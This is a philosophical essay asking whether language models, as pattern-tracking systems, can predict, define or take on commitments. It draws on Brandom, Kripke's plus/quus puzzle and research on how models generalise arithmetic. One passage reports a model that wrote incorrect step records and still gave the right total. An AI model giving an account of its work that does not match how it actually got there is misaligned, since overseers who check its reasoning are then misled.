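# Whether Statistical Pattern-Tracking Can Capture Commitments Created by Social Recognition

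## What it means to capture a commitment

To have a commitment is to be bound to something, such as repaying a loan or defending a claim one has made. Philosophers disagree about what being bound consists in. Some hold that it is a pattern in how people behave, including how they react to one another. The philosopher Robert Brandom holds that people become bound by recognising one another as bound, and that no description of behavioural patterns can capture this. The dispute is older than language models, the programs behind chatbots, but it now matters in practice because these models learn from patterns in text and produce what look like claims and promises.

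### Two borrowers

Suppose a bank lends $10,000 to each of two people, due in a year. A statistical model built from the bank's past loans predicts that 92% of borrowers like the first will repay, but only 5% of borrowers like the second (perhaps a clerk approved her loan without looking). If repayment is all or nothing, the bank can expect an average of $9,200 from loans like the first and $500 from loans like the second. An investor who bought the two loans would price them accordingly, even though both borrowers owe $10,000.

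The forecast and the debt can also change independently. If the first borrower loses her job, her forecast might drop from 92% to 40%, but she still owes the same amount. If the bank forgives the loan, the debt disappears immediately, though a proud borrower might keep sending money.

The two borrowers share a normative status, which is a standing that determines what someone ought to do or may do, but not what she will do. Commitment is the status of being bound to something, and entitlement is the status of having the right to a claim or an action. Each borrower is committed to paying, and the bank is entitled to the money when it falls due. Until then, the borrower is entitled to spend it.

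Statuses differ from normative attitudes, which are ways of taking or treating someone, oneself included, as committed or entitled. In *Recollection and Recognition*, his lectures on Hegel, Brandom (2019) distinguishes attributing a status to another person from acknowledging it oneself. Neither requires an explicit statement about obligation. The bank attributes the debt when it sends a reminder or charges a late fee, and the borrower acknowledges it when she puts money aside or apologises for being late.

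An attitude can be mistaken about the status. The clerk might enter $12,000 in the ledger by mistake, or the borrower might sincerely believe that she made the last payment in March. Brandom allows that people sometimes attribute responsibilities that others do not have, or claim authority they lack. Yet he also thinks that attitudes create statuses, provided that different people's attitudes fit together in the right way, and much of the difficulty of his theory lies in reconciling these two claims.

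Assertions have the same structure as the loan, and they matter more for language models, which make many statements but don't lend money. In an interview with Richard Marshall, Brandom described making a claim as undertaking a commitment. In his example, someone who says that a coin is copper has committed herself to its melting at 1085 °C, whether or not she knows it. If someone asked her for the melting point, she might guess 600 °C. A correct forecast of her answer would then be 600 °C, even though she is committed to 1085 °C.

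### How a pattern-tracking system learns

A pattern-tracking system is one whose behaviour comes from learning statistical regularities in data. The bank's model is a small example and a language model a very large one. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe how developers build the large kind. The system is a neural network, a mass of simple units whose connections carry numerical weights. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and for any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for each token that might come next. In pretraining, the main stage of learning, an algorithm adjusts the weights step by step so as to lower the average, over a corpus that often contains trillions of words, of

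−log p(next token | earlier tokens).

The quantity is a penalty that is higher when the model gave the actual next token a lower probability. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01.

Suppose that in the corpus "repay" follows "the borrower promised to" seven times in ten, and "return" follows it the other three times. A model that gives "repay" probability p and "return" probability 1 − p has an average penalty of −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. So the model does best by matching the frequencies in the text, including those of mistakes. If three writers in ten make a certain spelling mistake in a certain context, the penalty is lowest for a model that gives the mistake a probability of 0.3.

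Pretraining yields a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Developers then train it further on examples of prompts with good responses. Next, they collect people's rankings of alternative responses and adjust the weights to favour the kind that people rank highly, usually aiming for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Some of the feedback is automated. For example, a program may check whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right. At this stage the model no longer learns simply to match frequencies in a corpus, but it still fits the definition of a pattern-tracking system because it picks up regularities in the rankings and test results.

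### Three readings of "only"

People who say that a language model "only tracks patterns" may be talking about the training objective, the mechanism inside the trained network, or what the finished system does. These are separate claims that rest on different evidence.

The remark is close to true as a claim about the pretraining objective. But Millière and Buckner call the inference from "developers trained it to predict tokens" to "all it does is predict tokens, so it cannot reason" the "redescription fallacy". They point out that it overlooks the later training and mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of the system. The objective can also affect more than the next token. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) proves, for an older kind of network called a recurrent network, that lowering the one-token penalty also makes longer stretches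 of the model's text harder to tell apart from real text.

The claim about mechanism concerns how the network produces its outputs. It might store countless fragments and blend the nearest ones, or it might compute something more structured. Examining its internal states can partly settle which. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should predict "are", although the nearest noun is singular. Millière and Buckner report experiments in which researchers erased the information about grammatical number from a model's internal states, and the model became worse at making verbs agree with their subjects. This is good evidence that the network uses a representation of number and does not merely copy from the closest noun, but it is evidence only about grammar. The corresponding question about debts would be whether a model given a story about lending internally represents who owes what to whom,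 or only tends to put "repay" near "loan".

As a claim about behaviour, "only tracks patterns" means that the system succeeds on cases that resemble its training data and fails on the rest. Sceptics can point to tasks where performance drops sharply after a superficial change of wording. A test could use a chain of debts in which Ann owes Ben, Ben transfers the debt to Carla, and Carla forgives half of it. The system must then say whom Ann has to pay and how much. If it fails when the chain is longer or the names are unusual, it has probably learned little more than what such problems look like.

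Behaviour also depends on what engineers build around the model. The philosopher and AI researcher Murray Shanahan wrote that a "bare-bones" language model does not really know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), he explains that he did not mean this to apply to chatbots in general. The bare model is a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability distribution, and it does nothing until someone embeds it in a larger system. A chatbot adds a loop that samples one token after another and a second loop that takes turns with the user. Other systems can also fetch web pages, run code or control a robot. He thinks the word "belief" needs fewer caveats with each addition. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that a model connected to genetics databases scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models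 without tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. In *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024), Downes, Forber and Grzankowski make the related point that users want jokes and advice, and will not be satisfied by just any next token.

### Predicting, defining and implementing

"Capture" is also ambiguous. It can mean predicting a commitment, which is forecasting who will owe what and what people will do about it. It can mean defining a commitment, which is saying what it consists in without using normative terms such as "ought", "correct" and "entitled", or disguised equivalents. Or it can mean implementing a commitment, which is taking part in the practice as lenders and borrowers do.

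The bank's model predicts repayment well. It gives the first borrower a 0.92 probability of paying, and about 920 of a thousand similar borrowers do pay. But someone could know that probability without knowing what it is to owe money. The same would be true of a better model that predicted the status itself, such as which debts a court will uphold. It might be right 99 times in 100 because it had picked up on the letterhead of the law firm that drafted the contract. Predicting a commitment also doesn't make someone a party to it. Borrowers owe nothing to an analyst who sells default forecasts to the bank, even if she knows more about them than the bank does.

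Defining a commitment is a different achievement from predicting whether someone will keep it or entering into one. One might propose that to owe a bank $10,000 is to be someone the bank will probably penalise unless she pays that sum. This proposal uses no normative words, so it is at least the right kind of definition, and it can be tested against difficult cases, such as a debt the bank has lost track of. But a philosopher who found a definition with no counterexamples still could not say which of the two borrowers will pay, and she would not have lent or borrowed anything by finding it.

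Part of the dispute is whether such a definition exists. Kiesselbach (2012), in *Constructing Commitment*, sets out a standard criticism of Brandom. If Brandom describes people's attitudes in purely non-normative terms, the description does not settle what their statuses are, and if he uses normative terms, he explains commitment in terms of commitment. Kiesselbach replies that the circle need not be vicious. If he is right, a philosopher can explain commitments usefully without defining them in the strict sense meant here.

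Implementation is the most ordinary of the three. Suppose one neighbour lends another fifty dollars until Friday. Both know the borrower owes it, and if she hasn't paid by Sunday, both know something is wrong. They manage this without a definition of debt and, very likely, without good forecasts of each other's behaviour.

This last sense is harder to apply to software. The bank's payment system records balances, adds late fees and sends reminders, all of which looks like treating the borrower as bound. Software can do similar bookkeeping for conversation. Brandom told Marshall that the artificial intelligence in one version of the video game *The Sims* rests on tracking how utterances change what people are committed and entitled to. Does such a program take part, or do people take part by using it? *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes participating in norms,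 which it says requires experience, intentionality and accountability, from being something that human agents use within a normative practice. By that standard the payment system is an instrument of the bank. That is uncontroversial, but people disagree about whether language models are also just instruments.

### The argument

With these distinctions in hand, the case against pattern-tracking systems runs as follows.

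1. No regularity of behaviour fixes what is correct.
2. Commitments exist because participants in a practice treat one another as bound.
3. That treating can itself be correct or incorrect, so it is not a further regularity of behaviour.
4. A pattern-tracking system responds to regularities alone.
5. So a pattern-tracking system cannot fully capture commitments, and it can neither undertake them nor attribute them to others.

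Premise 1 contradicts regularism, the view that following a norm is just behaving regularly. Suppose most borrowers in a town paid a week late. The bank could find this regularity in its records, but if premise 1 is true, it could not tell from the records alone whether paying late is allowed. The best-known support for the premise is a puzzle about whether a person's past sums can show that she was adding, rather than following a different rule that has given the same answers so far.

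Premise 2, the social part, relies on recognition, which means treating someone as able to bind themselves and to hold others to account. Recognition is reciprocal when two people treat each other this way. Brandom develops the idea in detail through what he calls scorekeeping, in which participants keep track of one another's commitments and entitlements.

Premise 3 blocks an obvious reply to the first two. A defender of regularism could grant that one borrower's behaviour does not determine what she owes, and instead look for a pattern in how banks, courts and neighbours respond to her. But the clerk who entered $12,000 was also responding to her, and he was wrong. According to the argument, if responses can be mistaken in this way, a pattern in them does not determine what is correct either.

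Premise 4 is the one premise about machines, and its meaning depends on what "only" means in it. The training objective alone does not establish the premise, because what a system was trained on does not determine what it responds to afterwards. The premise must therefore be a claim about the system's mechanism or behaviour.

The word "fully" in the conclusion allows for the bank's model to forecast repayment. The conclusion rules out that pattern-tracking can define or implement a commitment, and these two claims rest on different premises. If premises 1 to 3 are true, no pattern of behaviour defines a commitment, whether a machine or a human statistician found the pattern. The claim that a machine cannot undertake or attribute commitments also needs premise 4 and the assumption that nothing that responds only to regularities could take part in the practice. Someone could therefore accept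 the claim about definition and reject the claim about machines.

The first three premises draw on Brandom's work. Recent writers on language models have reached conclusions like 5 by somewhat different routes. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that in exchanges between people and language models, only the people engage in normative activity, by assessing the model's outputs and answering for them as they circulate. He thinks this holds however capable the models become, because undertaking a commitment requires being in a position where others in a practice can challenge what one says, impose sanctions and withdraw one's entitlements. Impressive behaviour does not show that a system is in that position, though he leaves open whether future institutions could put one there. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* adds that making commitments and being held responsible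 presuppose conscious agency and mental states, so new institutions would not be enough.

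## Why a pattern of behaviour does not settle what is correct

Premise 1 is that no regularity of behaviour determines what is correct. This is easiest to accept when something else clearly does, as the contract seems to for a loan. Paying late is wrong because the contract forbids it, however many borrowers do it. Regulism, the view that following a norm always means applying an explicit rule, generalises this thought.

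### Rules that need more rules

Suppose a loan contract requires payment "within thirty days", and someone has to decide whether weekends count. The bank can add a clause saying that "day" means a calendar day, but a borrower in Honolulu and a bank in New York may still disagree about when the last day ends, and a clause about time zones will contain words that also need interpreting. Lawyers stop after a few clauses because everyone involved understands the rest. If understanding a word always meant applying another explicit rule, nobody could understand the contract, because each rule would need another to interpret it.

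Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this difficulty in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil continues correctly up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012, believing he is going on in the same way. Wittgenstein compares him to someone who naturally looks from fingertip to wrist when another person points. The teacher can say she meant him to write 1002, but she was not thinking of that step when she gave the instruction, just as she was not thinking of 1868 after 1866. If she explains that she meant the next number but one each time, the pupil still has to work out what follows from that explanation.

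Wittgenstein writes that an interpretation of a rule "hangs in the air along with what it interprets". Any action accords with a rule on some interpretation and conflicts with it on another, so if grasping a rule always meant interpreting it, there would be neither accord nor conflict. He rejects that assumption, since people also show their grasp of a rule in what they call obeying it or going against it as they act. In his signpost example, training explains what causes a walker to follow the arrow, but he adds that a person goes by a signpost only where there is a regular use of signposts, a custom.

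Brandom accepts the regress argument. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), his main book on language, he concludes that some performances must already be correct or incorrect in practice before anyone can write rules down. He then has to explain what makes them correct or incorrect.

### Too many regularities

The simplest account of correctness is regularism, which holds that a performance is correct if it continues a regularity. Brandom rejects this view with what he calls the gerrymandering objection. Hattiangadi (2003) restates the objection in *Making it Implicit* as the claim that any finite sequence of behaviour is consistent with infinitely many continuations, and so with infinitely many rules.

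A short series of numbers shows how this works. The formula 2n gives 2, 4, 6, 8 for n = 1 to 4. So does

2n + k(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

for any value of k, because the added product is zero at each of the first four places. At n = 5 the product is 24, and the next number is 10 + 24k. Setting k to 0 gives 10, setting it to 1/8 gives 13, and setting it to (c − 10)/24 gives any number c one likes. Whatever the pupil writes next, there is a formula that he has conformed to from the start. If following a norm were just continuing some regularity in one's past behaviour, he could not write a wrong number.

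A record of payments also fits more than one rule. A borrower who has paid on the first of the month eleven times has conformed to "pay on the first of every month" and also to "pay on the first of the month eleven times, then stop". The second regularity is silly, but the objection holds as long as a regularist cannot rule it out without using a word like "correct".

### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke gave the best-known version of the problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman has never added a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some such limit, and 57 is just conveniently low.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. A sceptic then suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a different function, quus:

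x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Plus and quus agree on every sum she has ever done. Both give 5 for 2 and 3, 50 for 20 and 30, and 112 for 56 and 56. They differ for 68 and 57, where plus gives 125 and quus gives 5. If she wants to go on using "plus" as she did before, her past sums do not determine which answer she should give.

She might reply that she learned a method, not a list of examples. To add two numbers, she puts two heaps together and counts the result. The sceptic asks what she meant by "count". Perhaps she has always meant a procedure that matches ordinary counting unless one of the heaps has 57 or more things in it, in which case the result is 5. All her past counting fits that meaning too. This is the same regress as in the loan contract, except that the extra clauses are in her head.

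The sceptic doubts that there is any fact about what the speaker meant by "plus", not just that she can know it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the sceptic grants her perfect access to everything she has done and thought. If even then she cannot point to a fact that makes 125 the answer that accords with her past meaning, the sceptic concludes that there is no such fact. The sceptic accepts that 68 plus 57 is 125 but questions whether her word "plus" ever stood for addition.

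Kripke called the quus hypothesis "absolutely wild" and thought it intolerable to conclude that nobody means anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality* say that he was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him and did not endorse it. Premise 1 doesn't require that extreme conclusion either. One can hold, as Brandom does, that her past sums don't settle the question but something else does.

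Kripke set two conditions for any fact that could close the gap between how a person has used "plus" and how she should use it. The fact must determine the right answer in every case, and it must show why she should answer 125 when asked for 68 + 57, not just that she will. The second condition is controversial because several philosophers deny that meaning something by a word obliges anyone to do anything. This doubt hardly arises for debts, since to owe money is to be under an obligation.

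### When most writers are wrong

Quus is an artificial example, but the most frequent answer can also be wrong in ordinary text. Suppose a shop cuts a price by 20% and then cuts the new price by another 20%. A $100 coat goes to $80 and then to $64, a total reduction of 36%. Suppose six out of ten writers in a corpus say the total is 40% and the rest say 36%. A model that matches the frequencies in this corpus will give "40%" a probability of 0.6, and ten times as much text of the same kind would only make that estimate more precise. But 40% is wrong even by the standards of the writers who gave it, since most of them would presumably withdraw it if someone went through the steps with them.

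A model may well learn that accountants write 36% and people in comment threads write 40%, which would improve its predictions. But both habits are regularities, and a developer who tells the model to copy the accountants because they are more often right has used the notion of correctness without defining it.

Regularism is more plausible for spelling, because usage clearly helps to settle some norms. If nearly everyone wrote "miniscule" for long enough, "minuscule" would become the odd spelling. But most people can misspell a word for a time, and a regularist who defines the correct spelling as the most common one cannot make sense of that.

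### What people would say

Few philosophers argue that past behaviour alone determines what is correct. A more serious proposal adds dispositions, which are tendencies to respond in a certain way in given circumstances, as a fragile glass tends to break if struck. If someone had asked the woman for 68 + 57 a year earlier, she would have said 125. Similarly, a language model's weights determine what probabilities it would compute for prompts nobody has typed.

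Dispositions do separate plus from quus as Kripke first defined it, but they are finite. In *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), Paul Boghossian describes Kripke's first complaint as a point about infinity: if someone means plus, there are infinitely many truths about how she ought to apply the sign. She has no disposition to add two numbers with a trillion digits each, because she would die before she had read them. The sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for numbers like these.

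Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions are infinite in the same harmless way. A glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, even if it could never get there intact. Boghossian answered that the glass would not have to change to break there, whereas the woman would need something like a brain the size of the universe. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, and nobody credits her with that ability now. Boghossian seems right about the comparison, but it matters little for commitments, because nobody owes a trillion-digit sum and the doubt about enormous numbers doesn't apply to a loan of $10,000.

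The problem of error is worse, because it arises even for small numbers. The encyclopedia's example is Smith, who never carries. Asked for 19 + 19, she adds the nines to get 18, writes the 8, forgets the 1 and answers 28. If she means whatever function she is disposed to compute, then she means addition without carrying, and 28 is the right answer. Brandom objects more generally that if whatever people are disposed to do counts as right for that reason, there is no longer a difference between right and wrong. On that view, a borrower with a settled disposition to skip the December payment would owe nothing in December. Hattiangadi thinks Brandom dismisses dispositions too quickly and suggests the best hope for a theory of content is a better dispositional account.

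A machine's behaviour does not settle what is correct. Wittgenstein remarked that people who treat a machine as the embodiment of a rule forget that its parts can bend, break off or melt. The question can remain open even when the machine is in good order. Suppose a counter goes from 255 back to 0. It may be counting in cycles of 256, as its makers intended, or it may be failing to count to 256. The wiring can be identical in both cases, but the makers' intentions differ.

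### Better conditions and more people

A dispositionalist can respond by counting only what people would say when nothing interferes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a version of this response by Jared Warren. On his account, someone means addition if she answers with the sum in the overwhelming majority of normal situations, and if the ratio of other answers to sums tends towards zero as she faces more questions. He describes normal situations without mentioning meaning, as ones where she is clear-headed, not drunk or exhausted, and there are no mind-altering chemicals in the air.

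The encyclopedia's objection is that these conditions do not exclude a woman who means some quus-like function but consistently gives the sum by mistake. Warren could fairly reply that his theory leaves no room for such a woman, because it identifies what she means with what she says when clear-headed. The discount case is harder for him, because if sober, well-rested people keep saying 40%, his test implies that they do not mean what mathematicians mean by "percent". He could add that conditions are normal only once somebody has corrected these people's mistakes, but then his explanation of what a mistake is would be circular.

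What a whole community would say does not settle what is correct, because a community, like an individual, is finite, and all its members can make the same mistake. If all ten writers said 40%, the coat would still cost $64. Using the community as the standard may make individual errors matter less, since everyone around Smith answers 38 when she answers 28. It also separates what seems right to Smith from what is right, and Wittgenstein insisted that thinking one is obeying a rule is not the same as obeying it. But Wright (1984) concluded that a community ultimately does no better than a lone speaker at securing objective meaning, the kind that fixes in advance which uses are correct. He allowed that a thinner notion of correctness might survive.

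Kripke's own suggestion on Wittgenstein's behalf also appeals to the community, but more modestly. People may say that someone means addition when her answers agree with theirs often enough and her mistakes look like slips in a shared procedure. This condition does not define the right answer as the one most people give, so it is not regularism about the community. Brandom's alternative is social as well, but Hattiangadi argues that the gerrymandering objection defeats it too, because Brandom explains treating people as bound partly in terms of dispositions to sanction them.

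### Natural functions and learning biases

David Lewis proposed in 1983 to compare the candidate functions themselves instead of looking for more behaviour. He wrote that adding really is going on in the same way when the numbers get large, and "quadding" is not. He calls properties more natural when they group things that are genuinely alike. Green things, for example, are more alike than "grue" things, which are green before a certain date and blue afterwards. On his view, a speaker means the most natural candidate that fits her use, so she means plus, because quus needs an "or" in its definition and plus does not.

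Boghossian doubts that any single notion of naturalness covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another difficulty is that the woman knows what she means by "plus" without drawing any conclusion about which functions are natural. Social rules raise a further problem because they are full of disjunctions. Suppose a bank charges $20 for each late payment but no more than $60 a year. If nobody has yet been late four times, the rule without the cap is the more natural fit to what the bank has charged. Lewis could fairly reply that the contract and the bank's plans are part of the evidence, but the contract needs interpreting too.

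If Lewis is right, premise 1 still holds, since he agrees that use alone leaves open what a speaker means. But he adds naturalness to use, and naturalness is not a normative notion. Someone could then hope to define correctness in non-normative terms by citing behaviour and naturalness together, and the premise would no longer help to show that commitments are indefinable. Philosophers have not settled whether this or any other answer to Kripke works. Reiland's *Rule-Following II* surveys recent attempts.

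In machine learning, the counterpart to naturalness is inductive bias, which is whatever makes a system favour some ways of extending its data over others. A network that favours simple functions might learn plus from a set of small sums and never consider quus. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning*, reply that programming a network with a particular procedure does not give it a general ability to follow rules or show that it can learn new ones. A simpler reply is that a bias explains what a system will do next. An engineer could build a network biased towards quus that consistently answers 5, and we could call that bias bad only if we already knew that 125 was right.

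The theory of learning in the limit looks more promising, because it does not require a learner to be right after any fixed amount of data. The learner sees an endless stream of cases and succeeds if, after a finite number of changes, it settles permanently on the right hypothesis. For example, a learner judging the claim that every number in a sequence is positive can start with "true" and switch to "false" if it meets a number that isn't positive. It switches at most once and ends up right, although it may never know that it has finished.

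Barman and colleagues answer that this method assumes that "positive" keeps the same meaning as the sequence grows, which is what the sceptic disputes. The method also needs a stream of correct examples. A learner that watched the discount corpus forever would settle on 40% as the answer in six cases out of ten. Their appendix wrongly equates computability in the limit with ordinary computability, though their answer to the sceptic doesn't depend on this. A learner can settle in the limit whether a given program ever halts, but no program can decide this for all cases.

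### Adding longer numbers

Barman and colleagues use Kripke's argument mainly against benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to compare language models. Even a test with unusual questions only adds to a finite list of successes, so a high score does not establish that a model has learned the rule rather than something that matches it on the questions so far. Their experiments use tasks in which the rule stays the same and only the problem size changes.

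In the first set, the researchers trained six language models further on addition, typically with 50,000 sums. They limited the length of the numbers in training, then tested the models on longer ones. The figures show the percentage of sums each model got entirely right. The last column is for versions with added machinery for representing numbers.

| Model | Longest numbers in training (digits) | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer, with extra machinery |
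|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 6 | 30.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 |
| OPT-125M | 6 | 36.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| SmolLM-135M | 6 | 94.7 | 15.9 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 | 94.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.4 |
| Lucie-7B | 30 | 98.6 | 13.6 | 2.3 | 8.2 |

The drop is steep, especially for Llama-3.2-1B and Lucie-7B, which were almost perfect at the lengths they were trained on. GPT-2 and OPT had not learned even the short sums well. Part of the difficulty is keeping track of columns. When the researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B a signal marking each digit's position, its score on numbers three or four digits longer than those it was trained on rose from 0% to 34.2%, although the signal contained nothing about carrying. They acknowledge that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent the number and whether it can apply the procedure.

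A separate set of experiments covered ten models: Llama-3.1 at 8 and 70 billion parameters, Llama-3.2 at 1 billion, Qwen3 at 0.6, 8 and 32 billion, Qwen2.5 at 0.5 billion, OLMo-2 at 32 billion, and SmolLM2 at 135 and 360 million. One experiment paired each of 214 school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark with a new problem of the same structure. In one example, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model has to produce the formula (a − b − c)d, then apply its own formula to a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, sets aside 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each, which comes to $3,485.

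Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B scored 91.6% and 90.2% when they solved the new problems directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to apply their own formulas. With the quantities enlarged until the biggest number in each problem had 13 digits, Qwen3-32B fell to 43.5%, Qwen3-8B to 30.4%, and Llama-3.1-70B from 59.3% to 2.3%. OLMo-2-32B got none right, although it produced a correct formula for about 78% of the original problems. Much of the drop is probably due to difficulty with long arithmetic, since Qwen3-32B scored only 45.3% on the enlarged problems when it received the same labelled quantities and no formula.

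In another test, the models received a step-by-step rule for column addition and had to record each step. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 90% to 39% and Llama-3.1-70B's from 82% to 0%. Of Qwen3-32B's 90 correct answers at five digits, only 24 came with a correct record of the steps. For 55,900 + 40,560, it wrote a 0 at every step, which would have led to the wrong total, and then gave the right answer, 96,460. Anyone who checked only the totals would have thought the model was following the rule in the prompt.

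These results do not show that the strongest models have the same weakness. The ten models tested date from 2024 and 2025 and have weights anyone can download, and none is a frontier model. The researchers also turned off the mode that lets the Qwen3 models reason at length before answering. None of the models could use tools, whereas a model that can run code can add two 35-digit numbers with one line of Python. Barman and colleagues accept that tools or different training might extend the range, and say this fits their view because such aids add structure beyond past use.

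However, they go too far in saying that the plus/quus problem predicts the collapse. Kripke's argument does not imply that a speaker or a network will go wrong at 57 or anywhere else. To mark a model's 34-digit answer as wrong, the researchers had to know the right one, so they assumed the kind of fact that the sceptic denies. Even if a model added perfectly up to a million digits, the sceptic could define a new quus that differs from plus only beyond that.

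A failure to generalise is therefore evidence about premise 4, which concerns what pattern-tracking systems respond to, and not about premise 1. A person who gets a 35-digit sum wrong has made a mistake in addition. A model that gets it wrong has too, provided that the question was about addition, as the people who set it decided it was.

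## How people create commitments by holding one another to them

Whether a sum tests addition or some other function depends on what the people who set and answer it take it to test. Likewise, according to Premise 2, debts, promises and assertions bind people because participants in a practice treat one another as bound. Brandom has to explain how such treatment can bind people at all, and how it can bind them to more than they had in mind.

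### Taking the queen's shilling

In eighteenth-century Britain a man could enlist by accepting a shilling from a recruiting officer. The coin replaced a signature for men who could not write. In *Making It Explicit*, Brandom describes how officers in disguise abused the custom by offering the shilling in taverns to men who had run out of money for drink. Some of these men did not learn that they had enlisted until they woke up.

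On Brandom's account, undertaking a commitment means doing something that makes it appropriate for others to attribute it to you. The recruit did that when he took the coin. The officer attributed the commitment when he came to collect the recruit in the morning. The recruit had not yet acknowledged it, because he did not regard himself as bound to anything when he fell asleep.

Undertaking, acknowledging and attributing a commitment usually go together. Someone who says "I promise to drive you to the airport tomorrow" undertakes a commitment and acknowledges it at the same time, and her friend attributes it to her by not booking a taxi. Of the three, only attributing and acknowledging are attitudes. Being enlisted is a status, which the recruit had for some hours before he had any attitude to it.

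Brandom treats attributing a commitment as more basic than undertaking one, because he explains undertaking a commitment as doing something that makes it appropriate for others to attribute it. "Appropriate" is a normative word, so this is not strictly a definition of commitment. But it implies that the place to look for the recruit's commitment is in how other people treat his taking the coin, as well as in his head. Whether attributing is anything more than a readiness to punish is a further dispute.

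Brandom needs to claim only that the tricked man had enlisted by the rules of the practice he was in, and that others would hold him to it if he tried to go home. Someone can accept this and still think he had every right to run away. They might even object that the trick never really bound him, since a modern court would probably call it fraud.

### What comes with a claim

Like the shilling, an assertion changes a person's status, often by more than she realises. Brandom (2018) says that to understand an utterance is to know what the speaker has committed herself to, what would entitle her to it, and what is incompatible with it. He therefore explains a claim's meaning by its relations to other claims, which he describes in terms of commitment and entitlement.

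Suppose Ana and Ben work in a fabric shop, and Ana says of a small sample, "The swatch is red." Anyone committed to this claim is also committed to "The swatch is coloured." Brandom calls inferences of this kind commitment-preserving. Deductions in logic textbooks are also of this kind, but this inference depends on what "red" and "coloured" mean rather than on words like "if" and "all".

Other inferences preserve only entitlement. If Ana is entitled to say the swatch is red, she has some entitlement to say the roll it came from is red too. She isn't committed to that claim, because she might know the roll has spent a year in a sunny window. These inferences correspond roughly to inductive reasoning, in which good evidence supports a conclusion without guaranteeing it.

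"The swatch is red" and "The swatch is green" are incompatible. Brandom explains this by saying that commitment to one precludes entitlement to the other. A person can still be committed to both. People often contradict themselves, and someone who does is answerable for both claims until she withdraws one.

Incompatibility also gives rise to inferences. Write I(p) for the set of all claims incompatible with p. Then p entails q whenever

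I(q) ⊆ I(p),

that is, whenever everything that rules out q also rules out p. Take "vermilion" and "red". Whatever rules out "red", such as "green" or "colourless", also rules out "vermilion", so a vermilion swatch must be red. The reverse fails because "crimson" rules out "vermilion" and is compatible with "red". Brandom defines negation in the same way. "The swatch is not red" is the weakest claim incompatible with "The swatch is red", because it follows from "green", from "blue" and from everything else that "red" excludes.

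In Brandom's *Objectivity and the Normative Fine Structure of Rationality*, these relations form a hierarchy. Every entailment based on incompatibility preserves commitment, and every inference that preserves commitment preserves entitlement, but neither statement holds in reverse. The inference from the swatch to the roll, for example, preserves entitlement but not commitment.

A person can utter a sentence without claiming that it is true. If Ana says "If the swatch is red, it will clash with the sofa", she does not commit herself to the claim that the swatch is red. Explaining this requires a distinction between the content of a judgement and the act of endorsing it, which Brandom (2016), in *Panoramas of Mind and Meaning*, credits to Kant and the logician Gottlob Frege. A listener who attributed a commitment every time they heard "the swatch is red" would attribute some that nobody had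 undertaken.

### Keeping score

Brandom takes the idea of scorekeeping from David Lewis, who in 1979 likened a conversation to a baseball game in which each move changes the score and the score determines which moves are allowed next. On Brandom's account, a conversation has no official scorer, unlike a baseball game. Each participant keeps a score for everyone, herself included, and the scores can differ.

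Suppose Ben has read that the supplier is discontinuing every red fabric in the range, and Ana has not. The table tracks their conversation. On both scores, at every stage, Ana's claim means she is not entitled to say "The swatch is green".

| What happens | Ben's score for Ana | Ana's score for herself |
|---|---|---|
| Ana says "The swatch is red" | Committed to "red", "coloured" and "discontinued"; entitled to "red" | Committed to "red" and "coloured"; entitled to "red" |
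| Ben says "It's orange. That lamp makes everything look redder" | Same commitments; not entitled to "red" | Same commitments; entitled to "red", but owes Ben an answer |
| Ana takes the swatch to the window, where it still looks red | Same commitments; entitled to "red" again | No change, except that she has answered Ben |
| Ben shows her the supplier's list | No change | Adds "discontinued" |

At first Ben gives Ana the benefit of the doubt. Brandom thinks that speakers are often entitled to a claim by default and must defend it only when someone has a reason to challenge it. Otherwise a child who kept asking "why?" could take away anyone's entitlement to any claim. Ben's challenge is also a claim, and it commits him to the swatch being orange. Ana could have asked him how he knew about the lamp.

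The challenge removes Ana's entitlement on Ben's score but leaves her commitment in place, so he can still expect a reply from her. If she said "You're right, it's orange", she would withdraw the commitment and have nothing left to defend. If she shrugged and went on calling it red, Ben would still count her as committed to the claim but stop relying on it. As long as he accepts her claim, he can repeat it to a customer and refer the customer to her if he objects. By asserting something, Ana lets other people use it and takes on the job of justifying it.

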